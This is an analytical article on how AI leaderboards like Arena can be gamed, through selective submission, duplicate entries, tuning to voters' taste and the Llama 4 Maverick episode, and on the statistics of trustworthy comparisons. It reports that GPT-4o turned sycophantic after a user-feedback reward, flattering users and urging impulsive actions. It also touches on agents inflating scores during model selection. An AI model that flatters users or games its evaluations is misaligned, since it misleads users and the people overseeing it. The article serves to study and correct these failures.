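A developer with 27 such variants would therefore publish a score about 42 points above the variants' average. About 38 of those points would remain however many people voted afterwards, because voters prefer the published variant, and the other 4 are due to luck.

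The same arithmetic shows how much the variants' measured scores must vary to produce the paper's two figures. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is plausible for models trained with different recipes. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is more than the gap between first and twentieth place on Arena in March 2026. LMArena was right to reject the 100-point figure, but a gain of several tens of points is possible.

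### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

A published model keeps collecting votes, and these new votes have no bias from the selection. If Arena pools them with the votes from the private test, the luck in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the test's share of the total:

$$\text{remaining luck} \approx \text{initial luck}\times\frac{n}{n+m}$$

where $n$ is the number of votes from the private test and $m$ the number of fresh votes. Take 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each. The standard error is 7.8 points, so the published variant starts with about 16 points of luck. After 2,000 fresh votes it still has about 8, and after 25,000 it has about 1. LMArena is therefore right that luck disappears, but it may take weeks or months, and a new model attracts most attention in its first few days.

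If Arena left out the votes from private testing, it would immediately remove the upward bias that comes from publishing the best score. The public score would start with a wider margin of error, but it would be too high as often as too low.

An AI agent that searches for a better training recipe faces the same problem with a model judge. Suppose it tests 100 versions that are all as good as the baseline, with 500 independent comparisons each. The standard error of each win rate is 2.2 points and $e_{100}$ is 2.51, so the highest-scoring version will appear to win about 55.6% of the time. Testing that version with another 500 comparisons on new requests should bring the estimate back to about 50%. This check adds only 1% to the number of comparisons, but it works only if the agent doesn't use the new requests to choose again.

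New requests correct for chance, but not for a consistent bias such as a liking for long answers.

### Whether the voters' favourite is the better model

The remaining dispute is over the 38 points that fresh votes would confirm. LMArena considers them an improvement, since the published variant would win about 55% of its comparisons against an average variant. Singh and colleagues consider them a distortion and write that the selection bias never vanishes. That is wrong in the statistical sense of bias, because 1,238 is the correct score for a model whose true score is 1,238. Their stronger argument is about what that score measures.

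Suppose usefulness and presentation, such as length and tone, are unrelated and each account for half of the variance in the variants' true Arena scores. Then only about 19 of the 38 points reflect greater usefulness. If usefulness accounts for a tenth of the variance, only about 4 points do. If the variants with the most appealing presentation tend to be the least accurate, the winner may be less accurate than average. Nobody outside the companies knows these proportions, and they can't be learned by collecting more votes of the same kind. Style control would remove only the part of presentation's effect that its features capture.

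Developers often finish training with several candidates that are good at different things and must choose which to release, as Cohere did with Aya-Vision-32B. According to Singh and colleagues, a clear lead on an arena can sway that choice. When it does, the votes determine which abilities the public gets, even if no model was trained on those votes.

Selective submission also affects comparisons between developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly better on average than the other. The developer of the weaker family tested several variants and published the best, while the stronger family had a single entry, and the weaker family scored higher. Suppose the families average 1,200 and 1,220, each with a spread of 20 points. The best of 27 variants from the weaker family would have a true score of about 1,238, while a single entry from the stronger family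 would average 1,220.

The leaderboard would correctly rank those two published models by voters' taste, but it would mislead a reader who took it as evidence of which company trains better models. If both developers tested 27 variants, the stronger model family would usually lead again. Equal access would therefore fix this problem, but it wouldn't close any gap between what voters like and what is useful.

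### Which models voters see

The precision of a private test also depends on how often the site shows the model. Singh and colleagues estimated each model's sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which it appears. The highest daily rate was 34% for any model from Google or OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a small company. A model shown ten times as often gets ten times as many votes, so its margin of error is about a third as wide.

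These peaks exaggerate the typical difference. Each comes from a sample of 100 to about 200 battles on one day, and the researchers took the maximum over days and over a company's models. By the argument above, a company with more models in the sample tends to have a higher maximum even if the site treats all models alike. Still, the gap between 34% and 3% is too wide to be due to chance.

LMArena agrees that it shows some models more often. It says that it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of these. Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule from Arena's own research paper, which picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to

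$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}-\sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}}$$

where $v$ is the estimated variance of the pair's win rate and $n$ the number of votes it has. This is the amount by which one more vote should reduce the uncertainty. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to come up next as a pair with 10,000. The rule would make rankings more precise for the same number of votes, but visitors would see weak models more often.

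Developers whose models appear in more battles also receive more of the visitors' requests, which are useful for training. Cohere's share of these requests rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that over the whole period OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with published weights but restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

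LMArena objected to a similar figure of 8.8% and said that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two sides defined open models differently. Adding Singh and colleagues' two groups gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

### Retired models

Arena can't keep every old model in its battles. Its rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three developers offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues object that nobody can check this rule, because "series" is undefined and it's unclear whether a model has to meet both conditions.

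"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer battles between early March and late April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. By this measure, 88% of open models with restrictive licences and 89% of fully open-source models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models.

Retiring models can distort scores because a retired model's old votes stay in the regression while visitors' requests change. For example, the share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that was good at Korean but retired in 2023 would have had little chance to benefit from that increase.

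Removing one model from an arena can also distort the rankings of the others. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 battles used the first task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. When they removed D after the first 1,000 battles, B kept its early wins over D and avoided the later battles it would probably have lost. B and C ended up ranked too high, and A and D too low.

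A more extreme problem arises if retirement splits the models into two groups with no recorded votes between them. Adding 100 points to every score in one group would then leave the predictions for all recorded votes unchanged, so the data could not determine how the groups compare. The researchers demonstrate this with seven invented models but don't show that Arena's data have split this way. A few long-lived models with opponents in both groups would prevent such a split.

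Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that removing an influential model and all its votes can reorder much of a ranking. Retiring a model is a smaller change, because it stops new votes but keeps the old ones. Still, the finding shows how much the other models' scores can depend on one competitor.

Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30% of each licence group once the rankings have settled. This would treat the groups equally, though it would sometimes retire a better model from a strong group and keep a worse one from a weak group.

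### The rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues' most urgent request was that Arena publish the score of every variant it tests and never let a developer withdraw a score. They also wanted a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time for each developer. With all the scores published, readers could see that a model was the best of 27 variants and allow for luck in its score. But developers would have to reveal unfinished work, and some would probably test less.

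LMArena accepted neither request. In 2025 it promised to state that all developers may test several variants, to mark retired models clearly, and to label a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the published model had 2,000 new votes.

Arena (2026) last updated its policy on 30 April. A score that includes votes from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". As worded, this rule applies however many variants the developer tested. The developer must also keep the published model available to programmers for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever the result.

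That last rule prevents developers from withdrawing a public model that does badly, but it doesn't apply to private tests. Unreleased models still appear on the site under codenames. Arena has said that it publishes scores only for publicly available models, so the scores of abandoned variants remain private. A reader can now see that a score is preliminary, but not how many private variants scored lower.

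Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can appear on the leaderboard, although it says it usually collects more. At 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would initially score 22 points too high by chance. The preliminary label is therefore important for models released soon after a short test.

### Why extra copies help

A developer can also benefit from luck without any private testing, by putting several copies of the same model on the public leaderboard. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. Each copy collects its own votes, so its score has its own error, and the developer cares mostly about the highest-ranked copy.

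If 20 developers have equally good models, each has a 5% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, there are 24 models in all, and its chance rises to 5 in 24, or 21%, even though its model has not improved. Every other developer's chance falls to about 4%.

Extra copies also compete against every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes negligible when there are many models and many votes. The advantage from luck then outweighs it, so a developer gains by adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the developer cares about. The proof assumes that all voters share the same preferences and that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so it describes a different weakness from the dependence on third models that Fleisig and colleagues tested.

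To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and simulated new votes. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where the average pair of models had fewer than 30 votes, a single copy could raise a model by about eight places. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The best and worst models gained almost nothing on any leaderboard, because their scores are further from their neighbours'.

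### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require Arena to recognize copies, which would be hard because a developer could alter each one slightly. In their mechanism, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer must rank its own models. Arena fits the scores as usual and then lowers any score that contradicts this ranking. If $\hat S_j$ is the fitted score of model $j$, the corrected score is

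$$\check S_j = \min\{\hat S_k : k=j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

A model can therefore never score higher than one that its own developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model with a true score of 1,500 and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. The votes happen to give one copy a score of 1,506 and the other 1,494.

| Fitted score of copy 1 | Fitted score of copy 2 | Best score under the current system | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
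|---|---|---|---|
| 1,506 | 1,494 | 1,506 | 1,506 |
| 1,494 | 1,506 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

Both rows are equally likely. Under the current system the developer's best score is 1,506 either way. Under You-Rank-We-Rank it averages 1,500, the same as for a single copy, because the developer has to pick the winner before seeing the votes.

The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and votes per pair, a developer can gain at most a small amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. The bound on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. The bound holds whatever rankings the developers submit. In the simulations, the average benefit from extra copies was close to zero, though a few models in the middle of the ranking still rose by up to about two places because the copies changed the competition.

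Correct rankings also improve accuracy. Suppose every fitted score is within 8 points of the truth. The lowest fitted score in any group of models is then within 8 points of the group's lowest true score. If a developer's ranking is correct, the lowest true score among a model and those ranked above it is the model's own. The correction therefore can't increase the largest error on the leaderboard. In the simulations, the mechanism usually remained more accurate than the current system when developers made mistakes. It lost this advantage only when there were about as many wrongly ordered pairs as models.

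However, a developer may have reason to submit a false ranking. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model has a chance of leading its own leaderboard. An honest ranking puts the closed model first, so if that model scores low by chance, the correction also lowers the open-weight model's score. The developer would do better to rank the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard. Honest ranking is then the best policy with any number of votes, as long as the developer enters each model only once. However, two models may then appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

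Another version applies the correction only where the models' uncertainty intervals overlap. With enough votes, it ranks all models correctly even if developers have misjudged their own models.

The proofs assume that every pair of models gets the same number of votes and that all models arrive at once. The first assumption is far from true on Arena. On a live leaderboard, a developer could also add copies one at a time and rank each new one above the last until one got lucky. The mechanism also assumes honest votes, but Fleisig and colleagues show that outsiders can move models up or down a ranking by voting dishonestly.

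You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 variants privately and entering only the best, because a developer with one entry has nothing to rank. Hays and colleagues consider private testing useful, since developers need to know how their own models compare, and ranking a few variants takes far fewer votes than ranking a whole leaderboard. But they would require Arena to compute the public score only from votes cast after the release.

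## Tuning models to please arena voters

Besides choosing which finished models to submit, a developer can train a model towards what arena voters like. The gain from training persists as new votes come in, whereas a gain from selective submission shrinks. Whether the gain from training is worth having depends on what the model learned to do to please voters.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. A model of that name took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The ranked model was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, not the version people could download. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did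 not mention that the results didn't apply to the freely available model.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, with the requests, answers and votes. The entry's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its policies and added the released model to the site. That model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older. It ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

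Meta said it had optimized the experimental version "for conversationality", as AINews reported, and that it often tries out several variants of a model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. The Arena entry fits that description, although LeCun doesn't single it out in the quoted remarks.

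The drop from second to 32nd place can't all be due to tuning, because Meta had also tested 27 private variants before the release. But luck in the votes would give the best of 27 identical variants only about 13 points, probably too few to explain a 30-place drop. The entry also fell when Arena's researchers controlled for style and sentiment, so part of its appeal probably came from its cheerful tone and heavy formatting.

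Arena later required ranked models to stay available to programmers. This makes it harder for a developer to get one model ranked and release another, but the developer can still tune the released model to please voters.

### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from Arena data by fine-tuning the same base model three times. The model has 7 billion parameters, and Cohere uses it for its Command models. Each run lasted 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. The runs differed only in their mix of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% coming from Arena battles and the rest from a private collection covering instruction following, maths, code and several languages.

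The researchers then compared each model with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's original 500 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 30% of Arena data produced most of the gain, and a 19-point jump on 500 requests is far too large to be chance. If human votes had shifted as much as the judge's verdicts, the full rise would equal about 204 points on Arena's scale, several times the spread of its top 20 models in March 2026.

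LMArena rejects that inference, arguing that the experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a model judge, with no human labels. Singh and colleagues had relied on Arena-Hard's high correlation with Arena, but that correlation was measured on existing models, not newly trained ones. The objection is therefore sound, but it applies equally to any developer who presents a new model's Arena-Hard score as a forecast of its Arena score.

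The experiment still shows that a change of training data can double a model's win rate with a widely used test and judge, even without tuning the recipe. The reason is less clear, because the new mix changed both the requests and the answers in the training data. The model may have learned the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask, picked up a style that GPT-4o rates highly, or imitated better answers than the private collection contained. Training on Arena's requests with answers in the old style would help separate these explanations.

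Memorized questions probably account for only a small part of the 26-point gain on Arena-Hard. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If Arena-Hard overlapped with the training data to the same degree, winning every repeated question would account for at most 7 of those points.

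Arena's requests are also an unusual sample of what people want from an assistant. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A developer can adapt to this mix without training on Arena conversations, for example by using the requests to decide how much maths or code to include in its own training data.

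The MMLU scores are weak evidence that the gains are highly specific to Arena, which is what Singh and colleagues conclude from them. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that a model acquires during pretraining, so a short round of fine-tuning would hardly raise the score even if it made the model's explanations much clearer. The model with the most Arena data also did better on MMLU than the one with 30%. A better test would have been to have people compare the three models' answers to requests from outside Arena.

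### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Product feedback can have a similar effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

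The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes, which included better use of memory and fresher data.

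Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

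The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both measured users' immediate reactions. If people enjoy agreement, a model that has learned to agree will do well on both. The same problem arises when researchers use one judge for both training and the final comparison, though here the judge is the public. In its first post on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

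OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer users an optional early trial. An automated loop that keeps every change that raises its scores would also have kept this update, because the only warning came from people who could not yet quantify the problem.

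### Post-training as a competition

A developer that declines to tune for a leaderboard may fall behind one that does, so several recent papers study the incentives instead of any one company's conduct. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats benchmark-specific training as a way to manipulate an election. Each dataset in a benchmark is a voter that ranks the models, and a developer can pay to improve its model's position on some of them. The formal question is whether the developer can reach first place within a fixed budget. If the benchmark averages its scores, the developer only needs to find a set of improvements that fits the budget and closes the gap to first place.

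In that problem only one developer acts. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, let all of them respond to each other. Developer $i$ has a model with ability $\theta_i$ and chooses an amount $e_i$ of extra training for the benchmark. The model's score rises with both, though each additional step of training helps less than the last. The developer's payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

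where $R_r$ is the reward for finishing in place $r$ and $c$ is the cost of the extra training. The competition is in equilibrium if no developer can do better by changing only its own effort.

Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the ranking follows ability and nobody does any extra training. But an equilibrium exists only if no model can profitably overtake the one just above it:

$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r \quad\text{for every place } r \ge 2$$

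Here $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the least extra training that would move the model in place $r$ up by one.

Suppose first place is worth 1,000 training steps to each of two developers, and the weaker model needs 18 steps to overtake the stronger one. Its developer trains for 18 steps and takes the lead. The other developer responds with a few more steps, and they continue until one of them would need more training than first place is worth. That developer does best to stop training altogether. The winner then has no reason to train as much in the next round, and when it cuts back, the contest can start again. The proof that there is no stable outcome assumes each developer picks a definite amount of training, so it doesn't cover developers who randomize.

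The condition fails most easily when models' scores are close and readers care a lot about rank. Arena fit this description in November 2026, when 7 points separated the top two models. Arena gives each model a range of ranks, which could weaken the incentive to tune unless readers treat first place as decisive anyway.

### Tuning every model before the test

A benchmark's organizers can make it harder for developers to gain first place by tuning, even though they can't control how much developers value it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes giving every model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before testing it. This greatly reduces the advantage of a developer that has already prepared its model for the test.

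Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by training Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They fitted each model's progress with the curve

$$\ln\frac{\tilde v}{1-\tilde v} = \alpha + \beta\ln(1+e)$$

where $\tilde v$ is the score rescaled to run from 0 at the model's floor to 1 at its ceiling, and $e$ is the number of training steps. Without any common tuning, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, it took at least 384,668 more.

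The logarithm explains most of this. The first 18 steps multiply $1+e$ by 19, but after 3,000 steps, multiplying it by 19 again takes about 54,000 more. Larger models also gained more from training and had higher ceilings, which makes it even harder for a smaller model to catch up.

The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from extending the fitted curves, not from training for that long. The experiment also used only one family of models and treated model size as a measure of ability. The general pattern is more credible because Chen and colleagues report similar curves for eight other benchmarks.

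All of these benchmarks have answer keys. To do the same on an arena, the organizers would have to fine-tune every model on the same preference data, which closed developers might not allow. Visitors would then vote on versions that nobody can use outside the site. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is expensive and may blur the difference between what a model can do and how well it adapts to a test.

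Common tuning could also help a researcher check a post-training result. Wang and Heckel (2026) developed a variant that applies reinforcement learning at test time and needs no training set for the task. They found that it removed most of the gap between fine-tuned models and their base models on reasoning tasks, and they suggest that many published post-training gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. If an agent had raised a model's GPQA score by teaching it the answer format, that gain would probably disappear too.

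For open-ended answers, however, a model's familiarity with the task may be what the user needs. Someone who asks for a retirement toast doesn't benefit from a base model that could write a good one only after further training. Tuning both the base and post-trained models before comparing them would remove some of the improvement that post-training is supposed to produce.

### Whether leaderboards make models alike

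If all developers try to maximize the same kind of win rate, they may end up with similar models. In the earlier example, 60% of voters like brief answers and 40% like thorough ones, so a thorough model wins 40% of votes against a brief one. If its developer switches to an equally good brief model, the new model wins 50%. Both developers then offer brief answers, and the 40% of voters who like thorough answers have no model that suits them. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that an ordinary win rate can encourage such similarity, while some weighted win rates encourage developers to specialize.

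Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that protects voters in the minority. It would give developers some reason to serve that 40%, because if the top three models all gave brief answers, the leaderboard would have to place a model that gives thorough answers among them.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition between developers that may have different strengths. Each developer divides its investment among several skills to maximize its average win rate minus the cost. Developers that are equally productive at each skill can settle on the same mix, while those with different strengths may specialize. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive at one skill as at the other. Both invest only in their stronger skill, because an extra unit of investment there raises the win rate twice as much as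 it would in the other.

They then looked at Arena's scores from March 2024 to September 2026. From the category scores of each developer's best model, they subtracted the model's overall strength and the average for each category, leaving a profile of its relative strengths and weaknesses. These profiles were no more alike across developers than randomly shuffled ones. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the relative strength or weakness held in every quarter.

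However, this method can't detect a change that all developers share. If every company trained its models to write longer and more cheerful answers, their relative strengths in maths or coding could stay the same while the answers became more alike. The profiles also became less pronounced later in the period.

Overall scores did converge. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the 50th shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Voters declaring more ties could have caused some of this narrowing. But in the earlier example, a large drop in decisive votes reduced a lead by only a fifth, so ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

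### Evidence that developers still tune for Arena

Developers tend to improve most where they are behind. Raman and colleagues found that when a developer trailed the best rival in a category by an additional 10 points, its next flagship model gained about 4.8 additional points there. The estimate covers 12 developers and allows for noise in the scores. The pattern could arise because companies study Arena's categories and work on their weak ones, because they listen to their own customers, or because weak skills are easier to improve. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused it.

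*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no clear sign of tuning on ordinary benchmarks. It estimated models' abilities once from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimize for and once from ten others. The difference between the two sets of estimates was not statistically significant when compared with differences from random divisions of the same benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about arenas, where a developer can gain by changing style alone.

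Developers' spending on Arena's evaluation service shows that they value the information, but it doesn't show whether they train on it. Arena has defended such training, saying in its 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, quoted by The Decoder, that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious of Arena when a Gemini model led it by a wide margin but did worse in his own use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. He suggested looking instead at OpenRouter, which sells programmers access to many companies' models. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) reports a similar experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked 20th on Arena but first in OpenRouter's monthly table, with 1.21 trillion tokens.

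Paying customers have more reason than casual voters to care whether an answer is right. But their choices also depend on price, and the table measures usage in tokens, so one large customer or wordy application can move a model up. Arena and OpenRouter agree to some extent. In Raman and colleagues' data, models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of OpenRouter's tokens. But that range is wide, since a model with a 150-point lead wins about 70% of votes. A model could move many places within it by changing its style, and the usage figures would not show whether its answers had become more useful.

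## What a trustworthy comparison costs

To find out whether a new version of a model writes better answers than the old one, a researcher has to pay for comparisons by a model judge or by people. The number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how small a gain the researcher wants to detect.

### Prices

A full AlpacaEval run costs under $10 and takes under three minutes, according to its developers. A run has 805 comparisons, so each one costs at most 1.2 cents. The GPT-4 verdicts used to train the judge in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000 per 100,000, or 4 cents each. Prices still vary widely between judges, by 20-fold in the earlier example of Claude and GPT-4o-mini.

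Raters' pay varies too much to give a standard price, so this example only shows the rough scale. It assumes that a paid rater takes three minutes per comparison at $20 an hour, and an expert takes ten minutes at $120 an hour. The table compares their costs with a model judge's for one AlpacaEval run and for the 19,600 comparisons needed to detect a one-point gain.

| Who compares | Price of one comparison | 805 comparisons | 19,600 comparisons | Working time for 19,600 |
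|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (AlpacaEval) | 1.2 cents | $10 | $240 | 73 minutes |
| Paid rater (assumed rates) | $1 | $805 | $19,600 | 980 hours |
| Expert (assumed rates) | $20 | $16,100 | $392,000 | 3,270 hours |

Recruitment adds to the delay. In *HUMAINE*, a study by Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, more than 20,000 people in the US and UK held conversations of at least three turns with pairs of anonymous models. They made 21,352 judgements on 27 models, or about 1,600 per model but only 61 per pair, so a direct comparison of two models has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

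Experts are also hard to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert evaluation of models on executive decisions, warns that an organization eventually loses access to its original experts. Adding a newer model then means repeating the whole study with different experts, whose scores would differ somewhat.

Public arenas don't pay their voters, but developers have to wait for the votes. On Arena, 19,600 votes is nearly half of what the average model on the text leaderboard has collected. Dubois and colleagues consider live human voting too expensive to use during model development. Smaller leaderboards are much less precise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's maths leaderboard had a range of ranks from 1st to 29th.

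### How many comparisons a small gain needs

With 805 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A one-point gain is therefore well within the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for planning a test, which for a single win rate reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one comparison, which is 0.25 near an even contest. The two $z$ values, which set the error rates, are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the power).

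| Gain over 50% | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power | Judge's price at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 1,050 | $10 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 2,920 | $27 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 6,570 | $61 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 26,300 | $240 |

Halving the gain quadruples the cost. One AlpacaEval run can reliably detect a gain of about 5 points and not much less.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 human votes to estimate the gain before planning the full test. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the full test needs 731 votes for 90% power. Lee rightly warns that stopping at 500 votes without a significant difference does not show that the models are equal. But the estimate of 731 is itself uncertain, because a pilot of 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points. The true win rate could easily be 63%, which would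 need only about 160 votes, or 50%, which would mean there is no difference to detect.

Lee also looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. The median pair was so uneven that 26 votes would have been enough, while 17.6% of pairs were within 10 points of an even contest. Two versions of the same model will usually be in that closer group.

All these numbers assume independent comparisons. When a test includes related questions, such as several about one passage, the real standard error can be much larger than that assumption implies. Miller found it to be three times as large on one reading test. A preference test with many rewordings of the same request would have the same problem.

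*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a researcher needs four times as many comparisons to reach the reported precision. More comparisons won't reduce any error that comes from the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions, because every comparison in the run uses the same judge and wording.

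### Pairing, repeated answers and better requests

Researchers often score the old and new versions against a common baseline instead of against each other. If each version answers different requests, the variance of the difference doubles, and a one-point gain needs about 39,200 comparisons per version. If both answer the same requests, the number falls to about

$$39{,}200\,(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' results. It is 19,600 at a correlation of 0.5 and 7,800 at 0.8. Pairing works because a request that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out.

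In an example of pairing, Miller calculates that it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores correlate at 0.5. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough.

Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces another source of noise, the random variation between a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies both pairing and averaging to HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems. Without either method, two models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is significant. Either one alone lowers this to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, but the same reasoning applies to preferences.

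Suppose that the new version's chance of winning varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each version writes $K$ answers per request. The standard error over 805 requests is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.24/K}{805}}$$

Increasing the number of answers per request from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gain from 4.9 points to 1.8, for about $100. Further answers help less and less, and no number of them would make a comparison on these 805 requests reliably detect a gain smaller than about one point, because another set of requests might favour the old version.

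If an improvement affects only some kinds of request, testing on those requests can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose the new version wins 60% of the time on a fifth of requests and 50% on the rest. Its overall win rate is 52%, which takes 4,900 comparisons to detect at 80% power. Testing only on the affected fifth would take about 200, although the result would apply only to requests of that kind.

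The researcher first has to find that fifth. Lee analyses a two-stage method that spends a small part of the budget screening every type of request and the rest on the most informative types. He proves that no such method can do much better than ordinary proportional sampling when the improvement is spread across all types, and finds that it usually is on both Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. The suggested screening budget is also small. With ten types, it can be as low as 23 judgements per type, which leaves a standard error of 10 points on each.

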